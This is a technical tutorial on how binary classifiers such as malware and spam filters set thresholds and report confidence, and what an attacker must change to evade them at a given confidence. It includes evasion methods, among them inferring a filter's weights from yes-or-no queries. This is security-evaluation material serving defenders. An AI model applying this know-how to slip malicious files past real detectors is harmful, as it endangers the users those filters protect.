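# Decision thresholds and confidence in binary classifiers, and what an attacker's confidence target changes

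## A binary classifier as a threshold on a weighted sum of learned features

A binary classifier is a program that sorts inputs into two classes, as spam filters, malware detectors and fraud alarms do. Most binary classifiers reduce the input to a single number, the score, and compare it with a fixed threshold. A malware detector, for example, labels a file "malicious" if its score falls on one side of the threshold and "benign" if it falls on the other. Many classifiers also convert the score into a probability, which users read as the classifier's confidence in its answer.

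An attacker who wants to get a bad input past such a filter can change it just enough to move the score across the threshold, or keep changing it until the filter assigns the wrong class with high confidence. The second approach requires a larger change, and how much larger depends on the weights, the threshold and the conversion from score to probability. Test results are hard to interpret unless those quantities are recorded.

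### The score, the threshold and the starting margin

Suppose a mail gateway has to decide whether an attached file is malicious. The file, x, arrives as a long string of bytes, and a rule written directly on bytes would be hopeless. So the filter first computes some numbers from it: how much script the file contains, say, or how much of its content looks scrambled. Each such number is a feature, φ_i(x). Engineers design some features by hand; in a neural network, training produces them. Every feature has a weight w_i, positive if larger values point towards "malicious" and negative if they point towards "benign". The bias b is a constant that enters the sum whatever the file contains. Together they give the score:

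g(x) = w·φ(x) + b = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + b

The filter flags the file if g(x) ≥ t, where t is the decision threshold, set to 0 unless stated otherwise. (Older papers call g the discriminant function.) The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score equals t. It is flat in feature space (a line for two features, a plane for three). Depending on the features, it can be highly irregular in the space of raw files or images, and this causes most of the difficulty in attacking neural networks.

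A small example will serve throughout. Let the filter have three features: φ₁ for the amount of embedded script, φ₂ for how closely the layout resembles ordinary office documents, and φ₃ for the amount of scrambled content. The names are invented and only hold the arithmetic in place. The weights are w = (2, −1, 2) and the bias is b = −1. A file arrives with features (1.5, 0.5, 1), and its score is

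g(x) = 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 − 1 = 3.5.

The filter flags the input because its score of 3.5 is above the threshold of 0. The starting margin, m, is the distance between the unmodified input's score and the threshold, so here m = 3.5. An attacker has to lower the score by this amount.

Raising t has the same effect on decisions as lowering b by the same amount, because w·φ(x) + b ≥ t is equivalent to w·φ(x) + (b − t) ≥ 0. An operator who raises the threshold from 0 to 1 gets the same decisions as one who lowers the bias from −1 to −2, and the example file has a margin of 2.5 in both cases. A paper that studies only decisions can therefore fix t = 0 without losing generality. The two changes affect confidence differently. Raising t leaves the file's score at 3.5 and the probability computed from it unchanged, whereas lowering b reduces the score to 2.5 and also lowers the reported probability.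 A tester who hears that "the threshold was raised" should ask which change was made.

The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) works this out for a naive Bayes spam filter, a simple statistical model whose score is the logarithm of the odds that a message is spam. The filter should flag a message when those odds exceed the loss from flagging an innocent message divided by the loss from letting a malicious one through. The threshold is the logarithm of that ratio. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, t = ln 10, about 2.3. If the example file's score is read as log-odds, this threshold reduces its margin from 3.5 to 1.2. Protecting legitimate mail in this way therefore shortens the attacker's distance to the threshold by about two thirds.

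In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then tried to evade them by adding words typical of legitimate mail to spam. They set the thresholds so that each filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate messages. They also briefly tried a limit of 5%, which requires a higher threshold, and found those filters more vulnerable to the attack. This is to be expected, because a higher threshold leaves a smaller margin between it and the spam's original score.

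Scores from different classifiers do not share a unit. Multiplying w, b and t by ten changes no decisions, but the example file then scores 35, so a margin of 3.5 in one filter may be equivalent to a margin of 35 in another. Lowd and Meek dealt with this by rescaling each filter's weights so that the median caught spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. A feature with a weight of −0.01 then moves that message 1% of the way to the threshold. On that scale, the most negative weight was −0.13 in their naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in their maximum-entropy filter (another name for logistic regression), where a single feature could therefore move the message nearly two thirds of the way. Yet the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false-alarm rate. Large weights help only an attacker who can find them, and naive Bayes was somewhat easier to beat when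 spammers had to guess words without access to the filter.

### Which features count, and which ones an attacker can turn

The most general statement of this kind of classifier comes from work on image recognition. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, let a feature be any function from inputs to real numbers, scaled for convenience to have mean zero and variance one. A classifier is then a triple C = (F, w, b): a set of features F, a weight for each of them, and a bias. Its answer is the sign of the sum,

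C(x) = sgn(b + Σ w_f · f(x)), summed over the features f in F,

with the two classes labelled +1 and −1. This is the mail filter again, with t = 0. The definition does not require that a feature make sense to a person. "How furry is this animal?" qualifies, and so does a faint pattern of pixels that nobody would notice.

Ilyas and colleagues then define two properties of features. A feature f is ρ-useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is at least some positive ρ, where y is the true label, which means the feature tends to point to the correct label. It is γ-robustly useful if the average is still at least γ > 0 after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to every input. If a feature has an average of 0.6 and the allowed changes can lower y·f(x) by 0.5 on each input, the average is still 0.1 and the feature is robustly useful. If they can lower it by 1, the average becomes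 −0.4, so the feature tends to point to the wrong label and any weight the classifier gave it helps the attacker. Robustness therefore depends on the allowed changes as well as the feature. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, because any useful feature can help lower the training loss. In the mail filter, φ₂ could well be useful but not robust, because honest files do look like office documents and a malware author can imitate that look.

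Researchers dispute how much of classifiers' vulnerability to attack such features explain. For their main evidence, Ilyas and colleagues changed ordinary images slightly so that a standard network assigned each one to a different class, then relabelled each image with that class. To a person, every label looks wrong. A new network trained on these images still did well on the original, unmodified test images, so the small changes must have carried patterns that help with real classification. This shows that useful non-robust features exist, but not that every attack relies on them, as the paper concedes in a footnote. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that bypass these features and exploit blind spots in one particular set of trained weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if non-robust features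 were as useful as natural image features, we would expect to learn good general representations from them alone. The dispute does not affect the definition, because an attacker works with the weights a classifier has, whatever the reason training produced them.

### One form for several kinds of classifier

Quite different models reduce to a weighted sum and a threshold. What changes from one to the next is where the features come from.

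| Classifier | Features φ(x) | Weights w | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | which words or attribute values occur | log of how much likelier each value is among malicious inputs than among benign ones | log of the prior odds |
| Logistic regression | the input's attributes | fitted coefficients | fitted constant |
| Linear support vector machine | the input's attributes | direction at right angles to the separating plane | displacement of that plane |
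| Kernel machine | similarity of x to each training example | α_i y_i for training example i | fitted constant |
| Neural network with one output | activations of the last hidden layer | last layer's weights | last layer's bias |
| Neural network with two outputs | activations of the last hidden layer | difference of the two weight vectors | difference of the two biases |

The linear support vector machine (SVM) fits this form most directly, because its features are the coordinates of the input. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives the decision as the sign of w·x + b. Training picks the plane that separates the two classes with the greatest distance to the nearest training example. SVM papers call that distance the margin, but it describes the classifier, whereas the starting margin m describes one input.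 Training penalizes examples that score less than 1 on the correct side, so a score of 1 marks the edge of the training margin. It does not mean log-odds of 1, and turning it into a probability takes a separate, fitted conversion.

Kernel machines handle classes that no flat boundary in the raw input could separate. The idea is to map each input through some function φ into a richer space and run a linear SVM there. The trained weight vector turns out to be a combination of the mapped training examples, w = Σ α_i y_i φ(x_i), where y_i is example i's label and α_i is a non-negative number that training assigns to it. Put that into the score and φ appears only inside inner products:

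g(x) = w·φ(x) + b = Σ α_i y_i φ(x_i)·φ(x) + b = Σ α_i y_i k(x_i, x) + b.

The kernel function k computes φ(x_i)·φ(x) directly, without writing out φ. The sum can be read as a linear classifier in the hidden space or as one whose features are the similarities k(x_i, x) to known examples. The second reading is the practical one because most of the α_i are usually zero, and only examples on or inside the training margin contribute.

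For a neural network, Ilyas and colleagues take the features to be the activations of the penultimate layer, because these are the inputs to the final, linear layer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) does the same, treating each unit of that layer as one feature. This choice is a convention. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) report that they found no distinction between single high-level units and random combinations of them. That is consistent with the algebra, since the score does not change if the units are mixed by any invertible linear map and the matching inverse is applied to the weights. The score is therefore a more reliable basis for a test than any interpretation of an individual feature.

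Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) describe a network with one hidden layer in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that went online in 2017. They write h(x) for the weighted sum of hidden units plus bias, which is the score defined above, and g(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−h(x))) for the final output. Their general rule labels an input benign when g(x) < 0, but the network's g(x) is always between 0 and 1, so its rule has to be h(x) < 0 or, equivalently, g(x) < 1/2. An attack program also does better to work on h than on g, because the slope of g contains a factor g(1 − g) that approaches 0 as g nears 0 or 1.

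The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) is called the sigmoid. It rises from 0 to 1 as s increases and equals one half at s = 0. Logistic regression models the odds of "malicious" to "benign" as exp(g(x)). If p is the probability of "malicious", then p/(1 − p) = exp(g(x)), and solving for p gives p = σ(g(x)).

Many networks instead have one output per class and convert the outputs into probabilities with the softmax function. With two classes this is the same thing. Let z₁ be the output for "malicious" and z₀ the output for "benign". Softmax gives

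p(malicious) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₀)).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(z₁) leaves

p(malicious) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₀))) = σ(z₁ − z₀).

A two-class softmax is a sigmoid of the difference between the two outputs, and that difference is the score. If the outputs are z₁ = w₁·φ(x) + b₁ and z₀ = w₀·φ(x) + b₀ (where w₁ and w₀ are now whole weight vectors), then g(x) = (w₁ − w₀)·φ(x) + (b₁ − b₀). The mail filter could be such a network, with w₁ = (1, −1, 1), b₁ = −0.5, w₀ = (−1, 0, −1) and b₀ = 0.5. For the example file, z₁ = 1.5 and z₀ = −2, so the difference is 3.5, as before. Adding 10 to both outputs changes neither the decision nor the probability. If a test log records only the "malicious" output, the confidence can't be computed from it, and applying a sigmoid to that output alone gives the wrong value.

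The sigmoid is one of several functions that can turn a score into a confidence. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) defines a linear classifier as a score followed by any link function that rises with the score and stays between 0 and 1. Its examples are the sigmoid, a curve built from the normal distribution, and a step from 0 to 1. All three cross one half at a score of zero, so they give the same decisions, but they can give different confidence for the same score. The step outputs only 0 or 1, so it never gives a barely confident answer.

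### Describing an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. Altering the inputs to a trained classifier is called evasion, as distinct from poisoning, which is tampering with the training data. From here on, the weights are fixed and the attacker controls only x.

An attack must leave the correct label unchanged. If a malware author deletes the harmful code from a file, the file will get past the filter, but the filter will be correct. Vilucchio and colleagues make this condition exact by imagining a second classifier that defines the true label. An attack is consistent if it changes the model's decision without changing the true classifier's score. That is stricter than keeping the true label, so counting only consistent attacks gives a lower bound on how often a label-preserving attack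 could succeed. The usual robust error gives an upper bound, because it counts every answer the attacker can produce that differs from the original label, even if the true label has changed. Real tests mostly use a looser condition. With images, the experimenter keeps the changes small and assumes a person would still see the same object. With malware, the altered file must still do its damage, as Biggio and Roli (2017) note in *Wild Patterns*.

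"Small" needs a measure, and the usual ones are norms of the change δ:

- L1 adds up the absolute changes.
- L2 takes the square root of the sum of squared changes, which is ordinary distance.
- L∞ keeps only the largest single change.

The size of a change to the example file's features depends on the norm used to measure it. The change δ = (−1, 0.5, 0) has an L1 norm of 1.5, an L2 norm of about 1.12 and an L∞ norm of 1, and it lowers the score to 1. A second change, δ = (−1.5, 0, 0), measures 1.5 in all three norms and lowers the score to 0.5. Neither is enough to get the file past the classifier. The two changes are the same size in L1, but the second is about a third larger in L2. The attacker's budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, so it must be stated with a norm. A budget of ε = 1.2 in L2 allows only the first change, while ε = 1.5 in L1 allows both.

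A norm approximates how much a change burdens the attacker, with varying accuracy. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) lists L1 and L2 as the typical choices. For a spam filter whose features only record whether a word is present, L1 is a sensible measure because it counts the words the spammer has to add or remove. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) lets the weight differ between features, since a spammer loses more by deleting the name of the product than by deleting most other words. Norms cannot express some restrictions. In the PDF files that Biggio and colleagues studied in their evasion paper, an attacker could not feasibly remove content, and adding some could shift several features together. If the mail filter's attacker could only add things, φ₁ and φ₃ could never go down, and the only way to get past the filter would be to make the file look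 more like an office document.

In the arithmetic above, the attacker also changes features directly. That is reasonable for a linear classifier on raw attributes. With a neural network, the attacker changes pixels or bytes, the budget limits how much, and the features change as a result.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Biggio and Roli describe this knowledge in terms of the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A "white-box" attacker knows all four, so testing against one gives a worst-case estimate. A "gray-box" attacker typically knows the features and the type of classifier but not its weights, and usually collects similar data, trains a surrogate classifier on it, and attacks the surrogate. Some papers describe "black-box" attackers, who know nothing and can only submit inputs and read the results. Biggio and Roli rightly object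 that anyone attacking a malware detector has some idea of which features such detectors use.

Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek assume an attacker who sees only yes-or-no verdicts and starts with one flagged input and one that passes. The attacker changes the flagged input to match the passing one, one feature at a time, until the verdict changes. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight, and a binary search along it finds a point very close to the boundary. From there, the attacker measures how far each remaining feature must move to change the verdict, and these distances give the relative weights. When features are continuous, the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With yes-or-no features, it can be computationally intractable even to tell whether a given feature matters, but the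 attacker can still use polynomially many queries to find an evading input that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

An attacker who sees only verdicts cannot learn the scale of the weights. A filter with weights (20, −10, 20) and bias −10 returns the same verdict as the example filter on every file, but its scores are ten times as large. The attacker can use verdicts to find the boundary, but not to determine how confident the classifier is on the far side of it. That requires the weights, reported probabilities, or a surrogate good enough to trust.

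### Origins

Research on evading classifiers began with spam filters. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues treated filtering as a game in which the spammer looks for the easiest set of edits that removes the message's starting margin, which they called the "gap", and the filter's designer then adapts. In 2005 Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Both groups studied linear classifiers. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues showed how to attack any classifier whose score has a usable slope, including kernel machines and neural networks, and tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files. At the end of that year Szegedy and colleagues reported that deep image networks fail in the same way, and their term "adversarial examples" became standard. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the altered images in that work could be indistinguishable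 from the originals to the eye, and one altered image often fooled several separately trained networks. Many later papers date the field from this discovery. Biggio and Roli call that a misconception, and the earlier spam papers support them. The 2013 evasion paper also separated two goals that earlier work had mostly treated as one. An attacker can stop as soon as the score crosses the threshold, but a slight adjustment of the threshold undoes that success, so Biggio and colleagues had their attacker drive the score as low as the budget would allow.

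## Converting a confidence level into a score threshold

The sigmoid converts a score into a probability. A tester who wants to know what it takes to reach 95% confidence needs the reverse conversion, from a probability to the score that produces it. Set c = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) and solve for s:

1/c = 1 + exp(−s)

exp(−s) = (1 − c)/c

s = ln(c/(1 − c))

This function is the logit, logit(c) = ln(c/(1 − c)), where c/(1 − c) is the odds. A confidence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so its logit is ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

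| Confidence | Odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.405 |
| 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 1.386 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.197 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 2.944 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.595 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 6.907 |

The same table works for the benign class with the sign reversed, because σ(−s) = 1 − σ(s). The mail filter's confidence in "benign" is 95% at a score of −2.944. The example file's score of 3.5 means odds of about 33 to 1, or a probability of 0.971, that the file is malicious.

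Above 0.5, equal increases in confidence require progressively larger increases in score. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 takes 0.405, going from 0.8 to 0.9 takes 0.811, and going from 0.89 to 0.99 takes 2.504. Each extra unit of score multiplies the odds by e, about 2.718, but this raises the probability much less near 1 than near 0.5 because there is less room for it to increase. Beyond 0.9, each tenfold reduction in the gap between the confidence and 1 (to 0.99, then to 0.999) takes about 2.3 units, and no finite score gives a confidence of exactly 1.

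Rounding hides these differences. A log that stores probabilities to two decimals shows "1.00" for every score above 5.293, and in single-precision arithmetic the sigmoid returns exactly 1 for scores above about 17. If the probabilities have not been rounded, taking the logit recovers the score. Otherwise, the test has to record the score itself.

### A threshold from the costs of mistakes

The default threshold of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, which suits an operator who minds both kinds of mistake equally. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the threshold for unequal costs. Let p be the probability that a file is malicious, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the file has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and letting it through has an expected cost of p ×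 C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Expressed as a score, the threshold is t = ln(C_FP/C_FN), the same as in Dalvi and colleagues' spam rule. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should flag anything with a probability of at least 1/5 = 0.2, or a score of at least −1.386. This lower threshold increases the example file's margin from 3.5 to 4.886.

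Costs can vary from one input to the next. In Elkan's credit card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The same comparison of expected costs puts the threshold at a fraud probability of 0.155 for a $100 payment and 0.038 for a $1,000 payment, or scores of −1.70 and −3.24. A fraudster who raises the amount from $100 to $1,000 has to lower the score by another 1.54, even if the amount isn't one of the classifier's features.

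The rule only works if p is accurate. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although they tend to rank examples correctly. He recommends finding the threshold for these classifiers by experiment.

### A threshold from a permitted false-positive rate

Operators of malware detectors usually start from a maximum false-positive rate, the share of benign files that the detector may wrongly flag. They score benign files that were not used in training, sort the scores and set the threshold near the highest ones, without treating the scores as probabilities. With 10,000 benign files and a limit of 0.1%, the detector may flag ten files, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

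Limits on false positives are strict because benign files far outnumber malicious ones. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, put the ratio on a network at about 80 to 1 and report that the desired false-positive rate for production systems is at most 0.1% and preferably 0.001%. With 80,000 benign files and 1,000 malicious ones, a rate of 0.1% produces 80 false alarms, while a rate of 1% produces 800, nearly as many as there are malicious files.

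Suppose the tenth-highest benign score is 2, which puts the threshold at a probability of 0.881. A file that scores 1 then passes even though the sigmoid gives it a 73% chance of being malicious. An attacker who only wants the example file delivered has to lower its score by just over 1.5, which still leaves "malicious" as the more likely class. This is possible at any score threshold above 0, because a file that scores between 0 and the threshold passes with a more than 50% probability of being malicious.

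Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier malware studies either did not explain how they set the threshold or set it using the same test files on which they reported the detection rate. A deployed filter's threshold cannot be set this way, because the files it will classify are not yet available. By setting the threshold on separate validation files, they showed that the older procedure could misstate detection rates by 35% or more in relative terms. They also propose a combined measure, which takes the detection rate and subtracts the amount by which the false-positive rate exceeds its target, as a fraction of that target. A filter that catches 90% of malware with an actual false-positive rate of 0.11% scores 0.8 if the target was 0.1%, but −9.1 if the target was 0.01%.

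Even with separate files, the tenth-highest score is a gamble. It gives about a 46% chance that the true false-positive rate is above 0.1%, since ten in 10,000 is only an estimate. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) sets out a safer rule. The operator names a limit α and a tolerated chance δ of exceeding it. If the threshold is the k-th highest of n held-out benign scores, the chance of exceeding α is at most

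Σ n!/(j!(n − j)!) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n−j), summed over j = 0 to k − 1.

The operator then takes the largest k that keeps this sum at or below δ. With 10,000 files, α = 0.1% and δ = 10%, k is 6, so the threshold is the sixth-highest score and the sum is about 7%.

The procedure also needs a minimum number of held-out benign files. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if the highest benign score cannot meet the requirement, no lower score can, so the number of files n must satisfy (1 − α)^n ≤ δ. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets both α and δ to 10% by default, which requires at least 22 files. If δ stays at 10%, a limit α of 0.1% requires 2,302 files, and a limit of 0.001% requires about 230,000. The guarantee assumes that future benign files come from the same population as the held-out ones.

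Adjusting the threshold cannot fix every false alarm. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes a production detector for malicious macros, the small programs embedded in office documents. Successive versions of the model flagged the same 58 harmless files, which customers relied on. Most came from two commercial finance tools with large, complicated macros. Raising the threshold far enough to clear these files would have let almost everything through.

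### When the reported probability deserves belief

A cost-based threshold depends on the value of the probability, and so does reading "95% benign" as a 1-in-20 risk. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

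The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. The first has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 are right, so its accuracy is 0.85 and its gap is 0.10. The second has 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.70, and 28 are right, so its accuracy is also 0.70 and its gap is 0. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

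Errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin, and *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work showing that binning tends to make ECE too low. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a second measure, average confidence minus accuracy, and finds that language models are overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. A single average over all of a filter's traffic could hide a similar split.

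For years the standard finding was that neural networks are overconfident. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They suggest that training can cause this because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by making those answers more confident. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose, so the network's decisions improved even though its probabilities got worse. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a related explanation for why classifiers vary so much in calibration: developers often keep training as long as the error rate improves, even after the test loss has started to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss and stop earlier, and the base models in that study were well calibrated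 when they answered without written-out reasoning.

More recent image classifiers can be underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three current designs with three older ones on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, and found that the current ones were systematically underconfident on ordinary test images. ConvNeXt, one of the current designs, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. On four sets of medical images, however, the convolutional designs were better calibrated, whatever their generation. None of these networks are malware detectors, so the results give no figure for a mail filter, but they do mean that a tester can't assume a network is overconfident and must measure its calibration on the filter's own kind of data.

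Calibration also holds only on average over ordinary inputs. A file that an attacker has built to score −2.944 is not an ordinary input, so the operator cannot use the 5% risk attached to that score to judge it. Some attacks target the calibration itself, which matters most where a filter rejects low-confidence inputs.

### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

An operator can repair the probabilities without retraining the classifier. Platt scaling fits a small logistic regression whose only input is the score. It reports

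q = σ(a × g(x) + b′),

where a and b′ come from labelled examples kept out of training, chosen to make the true labels as probable as possible. (The prime keeps b′ apart from the classifier's own bias.) This is the fitted conversion that a support vector machine needs.

Temperature scaling divides the score by a single positive number T, the temperature, so that q = σ(g(x)/T). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that for a binary classifier this is Platt scaling with b′ = 0. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards one half, and a temperature below 1 moves them away from it. Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly effective. It cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and from 6.6% to 1.8% for a model classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

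With T = 2 for the mail filter, the example file's score becomes 1.75 and its probability falls from 0.971 to 0.852. Dividing by 2 never changes the sign of a score, so no decision at 0.5 changes. But reporting 95% confidence in "benign" now takes a raw score of −5.889, because the scaled score must still be −2.944.

Decisions at other probability thresholds do change if the operator keeps the same threshold after scaling. With the cost-based threshold of 0.2, the filter passes a file with a raw score of −2 before scaling, when its probability is 0.119, but flags it after scaling, when its probability is 0.269. A score threshold chosen from benign scores avoids this if the operator also divides it by 2.

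Platt scaling can change even the decisions made at a confidence of 0.5. With a = 0.5 and b′ = −0.5, a confidence of 0.5 corresponds to a raw score of 1, so files scoring between 0 and 1 change from malicious to benign. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only method in a broad family of linear rescalings that never changes a classifier's predicted class. A tester can therefore change T and know that any difference in results at a stated confidence comes from the scale alone.

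Fitting T is usually easy because the loss is convex, so a simple search finds the best value. But if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration examples, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, and the fitted filter makes every prediction with near-total confidence. Mattei and Loureiro warn that the most likely cause is a calibration set that is too small. An accurate malware detector calibrated on a few hundred files could easily have this problem. One safeguard is to forbid values of T below 1, although this would leave an underconfident classifier uncorrected.

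A temperature fitted on one population may not suit another. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 on ordinary images. On images with the highest level of corruption, the same kind of correction increased the ECE of EVA, another current network, by 0.034.

### When malicious files are rarer than in training

Training sets often contain a much higher proportion of malware than real traffic does. EMBER2018, one of the two collections that Nguyen and colleagues used, has equal numbers of malicious and benign files, whereas they cite a ratio of 80 benign files to 1 malicious file for networks. A filter that is perfectly calibrated on the balanced collection can therefore be badly miscalibrated on network traffic.

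The correction follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that a file is malicious equal the prior odds, set by how common malicious files are, multiplied by how much likelier the file's features are among malicious files than among benign ones. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

score = ln(likelihood ratio) + ln(prior odds).

The mixture of files enters as an additive constant. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, have the same structure in their equation for the decision boundary between two bell-shaped distributions, where the logarithm of the prior odds and the logarithm of the threshold appear as separate constants. If the share of malicious files changes from π to π′, the corrected score is

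g′(x) = g(x) + logit(π′) − logit(π).

Suppose malicious files made up 50% of the training set but make up only 1% of files in real mail. Since logit(0.5) = 0 and logit(0.01) = −4.595, the operator subtracts 4.595 from every score. The example file's score falls from 3.5 to −1.095, and its probability of being malicious falls from 0.971 to 0.25. Its features are still 33 times as likely in a malicious file as in a benign one, but real mail contains 99 benign files for every malicious one.

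The correction changes what an attacker has to do. With a threshold of 0.5 on the corrected probability, the file gets through unaltered. With the cost-based threshold of 0.2, the filter still flags it, but its score is above the threshold by only 0.291, down from 4.886 before the correction. For 95% confidence in "benign", the attacker needs a corrected score of −2.944, which is a raw score of 1.651. The uncorrected filter would still call a file with that score malicious. A threshold set by the false-positive rate moves down by the same 4.595 as the scores, so the same files get through as before.

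The operator should apply any temperature before correcting for the base rate, because Elkan's theorem on changing base rates starts from a probability that is correct for the old mixture. With T = 2, the example file's score goes from 3.5 to 1.75 and then to −2.845, a probability of 0.055. Reversing the order would give 0.37.

The theorem also assumes that only the mixture has changed, and that malicious files still look like those in the training set. Operators have little reason to expect this from malware authors. Even without an adversary, a change in the mixture may explain only part of a problem. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied a retinal-scan classifier that often gave the same wrong answer after the image was slightly rotated or blurred. Correcting for the difference in class proportions between the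 training and test scans closed about 40% of the gap between the model's accuracy and the stability of its answers.

### What depends on the scale of the score

Because rescaling the scores changes no decision at 0.5, the example file can face three filters that agree on every input but differ in confidence. Measured in units of the original score, the attacker has to lower it by these amounts:

| Filter | Reported score | Drop that reaches the threshold | Drop that reaches 95% "benign" |
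|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and bias multiplied by 10 | 35 | 3.5 | 3.794 |
| Original | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.444 |
| Scores divided by 2 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 9.389 |

Flipping the verdict at 0.5 takes the same change to the file for all three filters. A 95% target increases the necessary drop by 8% for the first filter, 84% for the second and 168% for the third. A vendor could halve its filter's scores, rerun a test at 95% confidence and report fewer successful attacks, even though every file would get the same verdict as before.

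An experiment by Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, also supports this. They trained networks to recognize handwritten digits with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and attacked them all with a simple one-step method. Under attack, the networks' average confidence separated clearly by weight decay, but their accuracy showed no clear order, and the accuracy curves crossed repeatedly as the attack grew stronger. This evidence is weaker than the arithmetic because training with a different penalty changes more than the scale of the score, but it shows the effect in trained networks.

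Two filters tested at "95% confidence" may therefore have faced attacks of quite different difficulty. Calibrating both on the same data makes the stated probability mean the same thing for ordinary files. Setting the target at a percentile of each filter's own scores makes it independent of their scale.

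## Finding the smallest change that flips the decision

The starting margin tells an attacker how far the score must fall, but not how much of the input has to change. For a linear score an exact formula connects the two. The distance to the decision boundary is the starting margin divided by the dual norm of the weights:

distance = m / ‖w‖*

The dual norm, ‖w‖*, is the largest drop in score that a change of size 1 can produce, so it depends on the norm that limits the attacker. For a limit in L2, it is the L2 norm of w. For a limit in L∞ it is the L1 norm, and for a limit in L1 it is the L∞ norm. The mail filter's weights are (2, −1, 2), which gives √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, then 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, then 2. The example file has a margin of 3.5. If the attacker can edit its features directly, the smallest changes that bring the score down to the threshold are:

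- 3.5 / 3 = 1.167 in L2
- 3.5 / 5 = 0.7 in L∞
- 3.5 / 2 = 1.75 in L1

### Why the formula holds

Chan (2020), in *ECE595 / STAT598*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, proves the L2 case by projecting the input onto the boundary and the L∞ case with Hölder's inequality. Hölder's inequality in fact covers all three norms. It applies to any p and q with 1/p + 1/q = 1 (p = 1 goes with q = ∞, and the reverse):

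|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q × ‖δ‖_p

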